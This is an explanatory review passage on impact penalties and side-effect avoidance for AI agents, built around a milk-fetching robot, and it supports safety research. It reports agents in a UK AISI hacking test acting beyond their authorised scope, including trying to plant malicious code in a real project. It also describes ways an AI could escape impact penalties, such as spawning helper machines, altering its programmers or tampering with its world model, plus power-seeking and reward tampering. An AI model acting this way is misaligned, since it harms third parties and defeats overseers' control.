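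The milk robot would learn only a yes or no for the vase and for the rug, not how much the owner minds, so it couldn't decide that a faint mark on the rug is better than no milk. It also couldn't ask about a feature that its model leaves out, so it would ask about the bath water only if the model distinguished that water from any other.

This is a very small step towards an all-values reward, because the owner's answers only permit or forbid plans and never give the robot points for improving anything. However, the rule forbids any state in which a protected feature has changed, whoever changed it. That would give the robot the same reason to interfere with a toddler in the kitchen as a starting-state baseline does, so the engineer would have to restrict the rule to the robot's own changes.

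### Learning a penalty from feedback

An owner who sees the robot heading for the vase can stop it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) turns such reactions into a penalty. The robot first collects feedback on its actions. It then trains a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty for actions nobody has judged. Finally, it plans again. The task still comes first, but the robot may give up a set amount of task reward, called the *slack*, to keep the predicted penalty low. Once the robot knows which actions do harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids them all by comparing its best reward with and without those actions. In the kitchen example, that slack is 0.4.

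The researchers tested several kinds of feedback in a simulated driving task and a task in which the robot pushes a box and may dirty a rug. Corrections, where a person stops the robot and names a better action, needed the fewest examples. Having a person approve or disapprove randomly chosen actions also reduced the harm considerably after 500 questions, although people may find it hard to judge an action out of context. Demonstrations were less reliable because the robot treated every departure from the demonstration as harmful and learned nothing about places the person hadn't visited.

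The milk robot might need only one correction to learn to step aside when a vase is in front of it, and the forest could extend the lesson to vases elsewhere. But the robot's state description has to include the right features. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor surface from the box-pushing robot's state description, the robot could no longer learn to avoid the rug. The method also assigns each penalty to a single action, so it would struggle with food that spoils because the robot opened the fridge and did a dozen other things without closing it. And the owner may not react until the robot has broken the first vase, which is one reason the researchers limit the method to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

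Unlike a list of permissions, the learned penalty can rate one harm as worse than another. It still applies only to what the robot does. The robot is not penalised when the toddler breaks a vase, so it has no reason to lock the toddler up.

The same paper also proposes changing the room instead of the robot's reward. The robot shows a person some of its planned routes, and the person picks the rearrangement that prevents the most harm for the least trouble, such as moving a vase out of the middle of the kitchen floor.

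### The written reward as evidence

The engineer has already given the robot some information by writing the milk reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one instead of as its definition. They assume that an engineer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings the engineer had in mind:

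P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in testing)

The number β sets how competent the robot assumes the engineer is. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer a range of rewards the engineer might have intended.

Suppose the engineer tested the milk robot in a kitchen without a vase. Rewards that score a broken vase at −5, 0 or +5 would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the milk reward doesn't favour any of the three. If the robot plans for the average, a broken vase counts as 0, and the robot takes the short route and breaks it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the candidates. The short route is then worth 9.0 − 5 = 4.0, so the robot takes the careful route, which is worth 8.6.

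They tested this in *Lavaland*, a grid where the engineer wrote a reward for dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later came across lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used their method mostly avoided it. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the three familiar kinds of ground. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had to infer the intended reward from behaviour planned on ground that the classifier had already sorted, which made the inference harder.

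Worst-case planning also requires the engineer to choose a reference point, or baseline, because the candidates' scores have no common zero. The researchers tried the robot's initial state, among other options, but got the best results with the average features from testing.

The milk robot would learn which parts of the kitchen its reward doesn't reliably cover. It would avoid a vase, but also a birthday balloon or anything else that was absent during testing, even something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. If the robot broke a vase during testing and the engineer didn't bother to change the reward, the robot could also wrongly conclude that vases don't matter. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the engineer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes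 gathering more evidence by having the engineer write a separate reward for each test setting, which the robot then combines.

This method comes much closer to an all-values reward, because the robot is trying to infer everything the engineer intended. In the toddler example, if one candidate gives a mishap −20, worst-case planning leads the robot to lock the kitchen door unless some candidate penalises confinement by more than 5.5. That is the same threshold as for a written all-values reward. The engineer no longer has to know the right weight, but some candidate still has to include the child's freedom.

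### What the room reveals

The argument that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves justifies penalising change in general, but it also implies that a robot can use the state of a kitchen as evidence of which changes matter. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, the robot observes a room once, works out how a person might have brought it to that state, and infers the preferences that make the state most likely.

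Suppose the owner has walked past the vase 60 times without breaking it. If the owner didn't care about the vase, each trip would have had a 5% chance of breaking it, and it would have had about a 4.6% chance of surviving all 60. If the owner did care, the chance of breaking it would have been 0.1% per trip, and its chance of surviving about 94%. A robot that started out undecided should now be 95% sure that the owner cares. If the owner put the vase there this morning and has passed it only once, the robot can be only 51% sure.

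Shah and colleagues combined the inferred preferences with the stated task and compared the result with two penalties in small grid worlds:

| Situation | Penalty for any change from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the shortest path | spares it | spares it | spares it |
| A toy train runs across the room | breaks it | spares it | spares it |
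| Apples hang near a half-filled basket, with no stated task | leaves them | leaves them | picks them |
| The train needs a battery, which the task doesn't mention | lets it stop | lets it stop | replaces the battery |
| A vase stands far from the person's usual path | spares it | spares it | breaks it |

The first penalty led the robot to break the train because a broken train stays in one place. The battery test shows why it helps to know something about what people value. Both penalties count inserting a battery as one more change. The robot that inferred what people value saw a running train and a missing battery, and concluded that somebody wanted the train to run.

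The last row shows the method's main limitation. The person had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the robot could learn nothing from finding it intact. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it considered routes that would have taken the person past the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase. The robot also learns little if it assumes the person has been active in the room for too short a time. The experiments gave the robot a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features, which no household robot will have.

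The milk robot would learn to protect the vase by the table but perhaps not the one on top of the cupboard. It could even learn about the bath water if the owner had been stepping round the bucket for weeks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends this reasoning by treating the state of a room as a choice the person made, which a robot can interpret the same way as explicit praise or punishment.

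The method can also give the robot new jobs. A milk robot that sees clean plates in the rack may infer that the owner likes clean plates and start washing up. Shah and colleagues weren't sure this was desirable, since a robot might do the job it has inferred instead of the one it was given. The inferred reward also depends on the state of the room, no matter who changes it, so a robot that has learned to value the vase has a reason to keep the toddler away from it. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what the person was trying to do from what the person was careful not to disturb, and using only the second. The robot would then no longer start washing up, but it would still have a reason to restrain the toddler.

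### What other people can still do

AUP and the future-task reward protect the robot's own options, so they don't discourage it from leaving the milk on a shelf its owner can't reach. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, replace the robot's prospects with those of the people who come after it. When the robot finishes, it receives a bonus based on how well others could do from the state it leaves behind:

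total = α₁ × task reward + α₂ × expected value of the final state to others

The robot doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over a set of possibilities. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are *caring coefficients*. In a simulated kitchen, the researchers compared this bonus with one based on what the robot itself could do next. Each cell gives the extra steps for the robot and then for the next cook:

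| Situation | No bonus | Robot's own prospects | Next cook's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook has a peanut allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next cook is shorter and needs the salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook wants to bake cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

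When the bonus was for the robot's own prospects, the robot cleaned the kitchen but didn't disinfect it, because it had no allergy, and it could leave the salt on the top shelf. Basing the bonus on the next cook's prospects corrected both faults. In the last row, the robot turned on the oven in advance and saved the cook two steps.

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) apply the method to people's beliefs. In one test, a robot without the bonus put all the kitchenware in one cupboard to save time, and the person who came for the dishes lost 7 points looking for them. A robot that took the person's beliefs into account spent 4 extra steps putting everything back where the person expected it. For the same reason, the milk robot would return the carton to its usual shelf.

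*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef that doesn't finish the milk if others may need some. A milk robot with this bonus would learn that its owner has to be able to reach the carton and that other people may want milk later. If the engineer included the toddler among the others, locking the door would reduce the bonus even if nobody had thought of confinement, because a child in a locked room can't do much. The robot would overlook anyone the engineer left out. It also needs a realistic estimate of what each person values. Klassen and colleagues call finding one an important challenge and suggest inferring it from people's behaviour.

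The method rewards help as well as penalising harm, so it comes close to an all-values reward. One version removes the bonus for leaving people better off than they were at the start, but *Be Considerate* warns that a robot could still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. Giving more weight to others, by raising α₂, isn't always better either. In a game where two agents made boxes one after the other with shared tools, a small α₂ led the first agent to return a key that the second one needed. With a large α₂, the first agent went to great effort to carry materials for the second, and their average reward fell.

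In an example from the 2024 paper, a robot and two people, Alice and Bob, each want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. She loses 20 points if anyone tramples them. If the robot's coefficient for Alice is 1, it walks round the flowers itself. If the coefficient is 10, it counts trampled flowers as a loss of 200 points, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob has to take the long way round. Bob had only planned his route, but the robot blocked it to protect something Alice values, for much the same reason that the all-values robot locked up the toddler.

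## Instructions in plain language and limits the owner leaves unsaid

So far the engineer has told the milk robot what to do with numbers. Many robots now take instructions in words, such as "Fetch the milk", and a large model turns them into movement. The owner doesn't add "without breaking the vase", because any adult would take that for granted. A model trained on a vast amount of text and pictures has also learned that the vase shouldn't be broken. If the robot's movements reflected what the model has learned, the engineer could do without the impact penalty and its settings.

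Two kinds of model control such robots. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), usually trained to imitate human demonstrations, turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. A *vision-language model*, like those behind current chatbots, can instead act as an agent that uses each new camera image to choose the next movement from a list, such as "grasp the object at this point".

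### Training against named hazards

An engineer can train a VLA to avoid particular dangers, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did in *SafeVLA* (2025). They specified safety requirements, deliberately provoked many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and trained the robot to do its tasks under a constraint on the cost of violations. On tasks that involved moving around and handling objects, this training cut that cost by 83.58%, and task performance rose by 3.85%.

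Unlike a general impact penalty, a list of named hazards penalises only what is on it. Suppose the engineer's list has a single entry, broken glass or china, at 4 units. The short route then scores 4 units and the careful route scores zero, because taking milk out of the fridge isn't on the list. The robot avoids breaking the vase at any λ above 0.1, and no λ is large enough to stop it fetching the milk. The 99 units of draughts and faint tracks, which left no workable λ for the general penalty, aren't counted either. But if the owner replaces the vase with a wooden clock, the robot knocks the clock over at every λ.

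The list also needs no baseline and gives the robot no reason to restrain a toddler, as long as its entries describe the robot's own actions.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that this kind of training penalises the expected total cost, which often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. The kitchen robot that met its average budget by breaking the vase on every other errand is an example of leaving violations. They train a second model to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. While it can, the robot pursues its reward, but near an unsafe state it concentrates on getting away. On five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. *VLSA* (2025) raises a similar objection and proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot is running,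 without retraining.

Someone still has to decide what the cost function covers. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA inside a video-prediction model, so the robot can experience the consequences of its actions without hitting anything. Its cost function measures the risk of collision, so a robot could avoid every collision and still leave the fridge open all night.

Tayal and Nambi relied less on a handwritten list by having a vision-language model score scenes for safety against a rubric. The model's general knowledge of what people mind supplied the safety costs, so nobody had to label them by hand. This may be the most promising use of that knowledge, but the scores can only be as good as the model's ability to detect danger. *SafeCasa* (2026) sorts robots' attempts into four outcomes, by whether the job succeeded and whether it was safe. (The milk robot's short route would be an unsafe success.)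 Its experiments found that models still have difficulty detecting physical danger reliably in realistic attempts. Speed also matters, because a warning is useless after the vase has fallen. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a layered monitor to balance speed against accuracy, but still found serious bottlenecks in how such models detect unsafe actions.

Training on people's reactions has made chatbots much safer, but it is harder to do with a kitchen robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that feedback on real movements is expensive to collect, and that a robot exploring unsafe behaviour can do physical damage, whereas a chatbot would only produce bad text.

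### Recognising a danger and causing it anyway

Household safety tests differ in whether the model has to act. In ASIMOV, researchers turned hospital injury reports into questions and graded the model's written answers. In IS-Bench, the model does a household job that can be finished safely, for example by turning off the burner after cooking. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers with its actions in the same scenes.

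They built 91 simulated scenes in which a robot arm receives an instruction that would cause harm if carried out. In one, the instruction is to close the microwave, and a cat is sitting in the path of the door. Each vision-language model did two things. It first looked at the scene and answered whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. In separate runs it controlled the arm, under a prompt that asked it to leave uninvolved objects alone but didn't mention safety. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

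| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Qwen did little harm mainly because it failed at almost everything it tried. GPT-6 Luna recognised more of the dangers than Claude Fable 5.2 but caused more than twice as much harm. The first column may overstate how well the models recognise danger, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

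The models' written thoughts help explain the gap. In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the danger or whatever was in danger. In another 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of seeing a risk, often using it only to describe where to put something ("just left of the baby"). In 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it when closing the microwave. In the remaining episodes, the model misread the scene, such as by taking a lit burner to be off.

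When no living thing was at risk, only an object such as a vase, the models overlooked the hazard in 70.0% of the harmful episodes, compared with 15–17% when a baby or kitten was at risk. They also did poorly when the harm would come later. When asked to put a closed medicine bottle within reach of a baby or next to food, they refused in only 6.7% of episodes.

Asking the models to reason briefly before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. So part of the problem is that models fail to use what they know while doing a task, but a reminder doesn't fix all of it.

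These scenes offer no safe way to carry out the instruction, so the only right response is to refuse, whereas the milk robot can walk round the vase. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that refuses too seldom would take a detour when one is available. The simulator also doesn't model breakage or heat, so Chang and colleagues counted arrangements such as a tissue box on a lit burner as harm.

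The eight VLAs in the same study hardly ever held back. They learn by copying task demonstrations, which contain no refusals. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on new demonstrations without hazards. One of the three, π0.5, then caused harm in 34.6% of episodes, up from 19.0%, because it had become better at carrying out instructions.

The gap between the two tasks suggests vetting instructions in a separate step. If a second copy of GPT-6 Luna had vetted each instruction first, and its oversights had been unrelated to the first copy's, harm would have dropped from 63.4% to about 2.8%. The real figure would be higher, since two copies of one model probably overlook the same things, and the owner would also have to deal with false alarms. OpenAI uses this kind of arrangement for *dots*, software agents that work continuously for their owners. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security,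 and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that owners can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

### Written rules for software agents

The companies that make these models also write down how an agent should treat whatever its instructions leave open. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told agents to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones" and to fit each action narrowly to the objective. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. If a user asks an agent to clear out old promotional emails, the agent should offer to archive them so that the user can get them back.

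Much of this resembles an impact penalty written in prose. The closest equivalent to a budget is the *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between user and agent about which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording it with fields such as a maximum cost and a latest time. The agent must stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

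If two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, the agent should take the null action, which is to do nothing. OpenAI recognised that stopping can also do damage, as when the milk robot lost power with a full jug in its gripper. An agent that plans an irreversible step should therefore prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by making a backup first.

The document also forbids the kind of meddling that an all-values reward can encourage. An agent may advise a user who is having trouble with a colleague, but it must never write to the colleague on its own initiative. It also may not enforce morality. A household robot under these rules could warn the parents about the hot pan, but it couldn't decide on its own to confine the toddler.

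OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences, such as the robot breaking a vase in its path, even if nobody mentioned the vase.

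In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line. He found that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from the *root* level, which nobody can override, to the *user* level, which users can override. He regretted this, although it may make little difference in practice. The change has some merit in a kitchen, where an owner might reasonably tell the robot to ignore the mess until the cooking is done.

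Two other passages that Mowshowitz picked out close gaps that impact penalties also have. An agent may not delegate an act that it is forbidden to do itself, so the robot couldn't ask the toddler to push the vase aside. An agent must also treat its side effects as real, even when the situation looks like a simulation or a test. Chang and colleagues had to add a sentence to their prompt saying that the home was real, because without it the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it.

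Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and character than on rules, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight. It should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked, and take special care before destructive steps. The phrase "if asked" covers more than any list could because it includes limits nobody has stated, but applying it depends entirely on the model's guess about what the answer would be.

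Neither company gives the model a deviation measure or a λ. The model has to judge whether an effect is large, whether the task needs it and how much the user would mind. This avoids the absurd results of a formula that treats oxygen like toxic waste, but an engineer can't calculate in advance which route the robot will take. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its models in use didn't yet fully reflect the document.

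### Agents that went beyond the task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine test of agents' hacking skills (*Incident Report*, 2026). The test gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the agents' scope. In the worst of these, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why the model Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind.

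The test conditions were unusually permissive, so the counts are a poor estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI still concluded that agents can cause harm by taking "unintended action beyond their authorized scope", even when nobody deliberately misuses them.

An impact penalty would have been hard to apply in this case because the evaluators wanted the agents to make large changes, but only inside the systems set up for the test. A measure that counted every altered file equally would have penalised the wanted break-ins along with the unwanted one. To penalise only the unwanted one, an engineer would have to specify which computers were in bounds, and an engineer who can do that can also block access to the rest. AISI has since changed its test procedures.

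### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often do subtract a penalty, but it measures something else. They keep a copy of the model from before this training, whose behaviour they trust, and penalise the new model for behaving differently. The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

total = task reward − β × KL

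KL = sum over all actions *a* of P(*a*) × ln(P(*a*) / T(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability that the new model takes action *a*, T(*a*) is the probability that the trusted one does, and β has the same role as λ. The policy with the highest total takes each action with a probability proportional to T(*a*) × exp(reward / β). This shifts the trusted model's probabilities towards actions with higher reward.

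Suppose the trusted robot learned from people and takes the careful route on 98 errands in 100, takes the short route on one, and stays put on one. The short route earns 0.4 more reward than the careful one. The retrained robot takes the short route on 1.5% of errands at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.1, and 97% at β = 0.05. With a large enough β, the penalty saves most of the vases because the demonstrators were careful, and nobody has to mention vases or measure impact.

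But the penalty depends only on how unusual an action is for the trusted model. If the new robot always does something that the trusted one does once in a hundred times, the KL is ln 100, or about 4.6, whether that action is smashing the vase or carrying the milk in its left gripper. Suppose the demonstrators worked in a kitchen with no vase and took the short route 98 times in 100. If a vase now stands on that route, a robot that always takes it will break the vase on every errand, with a KL of only 0.02.

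A software agent's actions are pieces of text. A command that deletes a folder can look much like one that lists its contents, and a trusted model that often tidies up files will readily produce both. The penalty for deleting the wrong folder may therefore be tiny, even though the user can't get the files back.

KL regularisation is also weak against rare, very large errors in the reward, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* identifies as the dangerous kind. Suppose a faulty milk detector gives 1,000 points when the robot waves a spoon at the camera, which the trusted robot does once in a million errands. If the new robot waves the spoon on 1% of errands, its average reward more than doubles, from about 8.6 to 18.5. Its KL is only 0.08, because it behaves normally on the other 99%. At β = 1 the robot would wave the spoon every time, because the KL penalty would be only 13.8 points against a reward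 of 1,000.

The penalty can also lose its effect over repeated training. Suppose the engineer retrains the robot at β = 1, adopts the result as the new trusted model, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds of the short route by about 1.5. After twelve rounds the robot breaks the vase on more than half its errands, even though it stayed close to the current trusted model in each round.

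The penalties in *Correlated Proxies* and the later work of Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring impact, because they also cover the states a policy visits. If the trusted robot nearly always left the vase whole, a robot that leaves it broken is penalised for spending time in states the trusted one seldom visited. The trusted model's ordinary behaviour in effect becomes the baseline, so a robot that mends a broken vase is also penalised if the trusted one never did.

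## Whether a penalty would hold a far more capable robot

The milk robot can break a vase or lock a door. A far more capable robot, like the one in Davis's poem, would have many more ways to make sure it gets the milk, and nobody could list them all in advance. The hope is that drastic plans all change a great deal or give the robot a great deal of power, so a penalty on either should exclude them without anyone having to list them.

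### Large changes and large gains in power

In Arbital's entry on low impact, Yudkowsky starts with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and go on filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact system would fill the cauldron and disturb as little else as it could. If people told it to paint every car pink, it wouldn't use nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. Yudkowsky hopes that "few side effects" has a simple core, which a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. "Bad side effects" lacks one because what counts as bad is as complicated as human values. A list of forbidden effects also becomes incomplete whenever the system learns to affect something new.

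Turner's version is about power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, he said that we should expect a robot with a slightly wrong reward to serve its owners somewhat badly, but that this doesn't explain why the result would be so bad that everyone dies. Power explains the difference, because robots with very different goals all do better if they stay switched on and control more resources, and they get some of that control by taking it from people. Turner conjectured that this is why goals at odds with human interests tend to end in catastrophe. If so, a robot that loses points for gaining power has no motive for the worst plans, whatever its reward leaves out.

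Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, supports part of this with theorems. If one branch of a fork leads to a single outcome and the other to nine, a robot with a random goal will find its favourite outcome on the larger branch nine times in ten, so most goals favour keeping options open. Turner's example of an exception, given on AXRP, is an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth but one. It could spend a step gaining the power to reach the last place, but for most goals it should go straight to where it wants to be. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such results can show about existential risk. One gap is that the theorems count over many possible rewards and assume an optimal policy, whereas an engineer trains one imperfect robot on one reward.

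AUP, which penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue auxiliary goals, already penalises some gains in power. In 2020 Turner asked whether it would still do so for a superintelligent robot. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The robot could build a device that watches it and holds it back whenever it pursues survival for its own sake. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same while its real power grew. Turner's remedy was to drop the auxiliary goal and use the robot's own task instead:

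penalty = λ × (gain in future attainable task reward, compared with pausing) / (what pausing would lose)

The penalty counts neither losses of ability nor reward that the robot collects immediately. The robot may fetch milk, but it loses points for becoming much better at fetching milk. In the *Correction* grid, this penalty stopped the agent from disabling its off switch at any λ above 0.125, while AUP without a model had needed a λ above 1.

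The new penalty does not protect the vase, because a robot that has broken it can still fetch milk just as well. Turner accepted this for very capable systems, where he thought limiting the robot's power mattered more than protecting vases. Rohin Shah's more serious objection was that the robot's ability to do its own task is a poor measure of its power. He thought the robot would probably either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ.

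Turner argued that λ would be safe to tune if catastrophic plans drew, say, ten times the penalty of reasonable ones. Suppose the careful route adds 1 unit of power, while taking over the house's locks and electricity adds 10 and raises the task reward to 9.5. As the engineer lowers λ, the careful route beats staying put once λ falls below 8.6, and the takeover beats the careful route only below 0.1. But if the robot earned points for every carton, and the takeover was worth 1,000, the takeover would beat staying put at any λ below 100, so the engineer would get the takeover first. The argument therefore needs Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on the task reward as well as a good measure of power.

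### Plans that score low and still do harm

A robot that searches thousands of plans for the highest total will also find plans that score low on impact in ways the engineer did not foresee. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If its measure includes the annual number of deaths, it may cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the number steady. It might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or steer them towards giving it tasks with less impact.

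Measures of physical change can rank harms badly. *Low impact agency* retells an example from Armstrong in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would count as a much smaller change because it would move so little mass by comparison. AUP avoids this error but may miss power that a robot holds through other machines, because the robot can build a second machine whose abilities don't count as its own.

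The penalty can also miss damage that either of two robots would cause. Suppose the owner has a spare milk robot that takes over if the first one pauses, and both plan to take the short route. Each compares its plan with a kitchen in which it does nothing, but in that kitchen the other robot has fetched the milk and broken the vase. Each therefore measures its own impact as zero, and the short route scores 9.0 at every λ. The careful route scores at most 8.6, and less if the measure counts the surviving vase as a change. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing this problem.

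Turner replied to such objections by pointing out that critics had repeatedly said AUP was doomed by some problem that turned out to be a design choice he could fix. He expected the second-machine problem to be fixable too, though he admitted that its survival through all his revisions was some evidence that it was harder. His record is reassuring for a milk robot, whose failures leave time for repairs, but much less so for a system whose first failure could prevent anyone from repairing it.

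### Predicting too much

If every action gets the maximum penalty, the penalty has no effect on what the robot chooses. Yudkowsky worries that this might happen only once the robot is too intelligent for people to shut down. A robot with a crude model of the kitchen sees its actions affecting only the milk, the fridge and perhaps the vase, so it would behave well throughout training. With a far better model, it would see each step altering next year's weather, and every action might then get the maximum penalty.

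Chaos also makes the penalty less effective against deliberate harm. If the robot's smallest movement will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, steering a hurricane towards a city adds little to the total impact. An engineer could count only foreseeable effects, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, but Yudkowsky asks whether the robot would then be allowed to release poison as long as it can't tell who will be hurt. That objection seems answerable, because a robot that can't identify the victims can still predict more deaths, and a measure based on total deaths would include them.

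AUP would barely penalise a milk robot for changing next year's weather, because the weather hardly affects how well the robot can wipe the table. On AXRP, Filan asked how AUP would cope with a gas made of countless particles. Turner suggested giving the auxiliary goals the same format as the main reward, which deals with objects rather than molecules. This should work for a household robot, but it may not work for a robot that could control the weather, because small changes in the air could affect what that robot can achieve.

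The robot must also calculate its impact from its own model of the world. *Low impact agency* points out that this gives the robot an incentive to change the model so that its plans appear harmless. According to the review, this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a robot that has avoided the penalty this way is also freer to pursue its goals in the real world.

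A penalty can also fail by growing too large. Yudkowsky recalls a proposed formula with a divisor that could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. AUP has a divisor too, the total value of its auxiliary goals if the robot pauses. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a state where this total is 0.00000001 and its next action changes the values by 0.8. At λ = 1, the penalty there is 80 million, which contributes 80 points to the expected penalty, eight times the reward for the milk. The robot would leave the milk in the fridge and spend its time avoiding that remote possibility.

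### Large tasks and other people's robots

A robot that passes all these tests may be too limited to be worth building. Shah doubted that a measure could ignore human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the robot do something useful. One reply is that low impact doesn't have to mean low ability. *Low impact agency* discusses Yudkowsky's *strawberry problem*, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. No current technology could make the strawberries, but making them would leave the world almost the same.

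Many of the most valuable tasks aren't like that. A cure for cancer makes patients feel better, reduces hospitals' income and increases the world's population. Exempting everything that follows from the task would also exempt the spread of self-copying pink paint, which is the same flaw the causal-graph proposal has. Telling welcome consequences from harmful ones seems to require the knowledge of values that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

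Yudkowsky suggests a more modest use for the measure: listing a plan's largest effects for people to approve. A household robot could report that its plan leaves the toddler behind a locked door for ten minutes and moves one carton. The owner would spot the problem without having thought of locked doors beforehand. The measure would still have to rank the locked door near the top, but this use doesn't need a correct λ.

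The penalty also does nothing about a neighbour's robot that has no such penalty, and it may discourage the careful robot from stopping that machine, just as it can discourage putting out a fire. Turner raised a related problem on AXRP. If companies could set how much impact their systems may have, competition would push each of them to allow a little more. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of allowing too much, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A good measure of impact would allow these companies to be cautious, but it would take an agreement or a law to make all ten do so.

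### What the robot learns from the penalty

The arguments so far depend on the robot trying to maximise reward minus penalty. A robot that scores each plan with this formula and picks the best does so by design, but a neural network trained with the formula may have learned to pursue a different goal.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training usually gives a system goals other than reward itself. The essay deals mainly with *policy gradient* methods, which make the actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But training hasn't strengthened a desire for button presses, so the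 robot has no particular reason to press it, and doing so would leave the rubbish on the floor.

One common counterargument is that training selects for high reward and so produces systems that seek it. Turner replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people don't make that their aim. Another common counterargument is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. But those proofs assume that the robot tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

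A little experimental evidence supports Turner. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models in a way meant to encourage them to tamper with their own reward. They found tampering in 7 of 36,000 cases, and Turner considered 4 of those doubtful. This counts against the idea that training reliably makes reward the goal. It is weaker evidence about cheating in general, since a model can exploit a badly written test without tampering with its reward.

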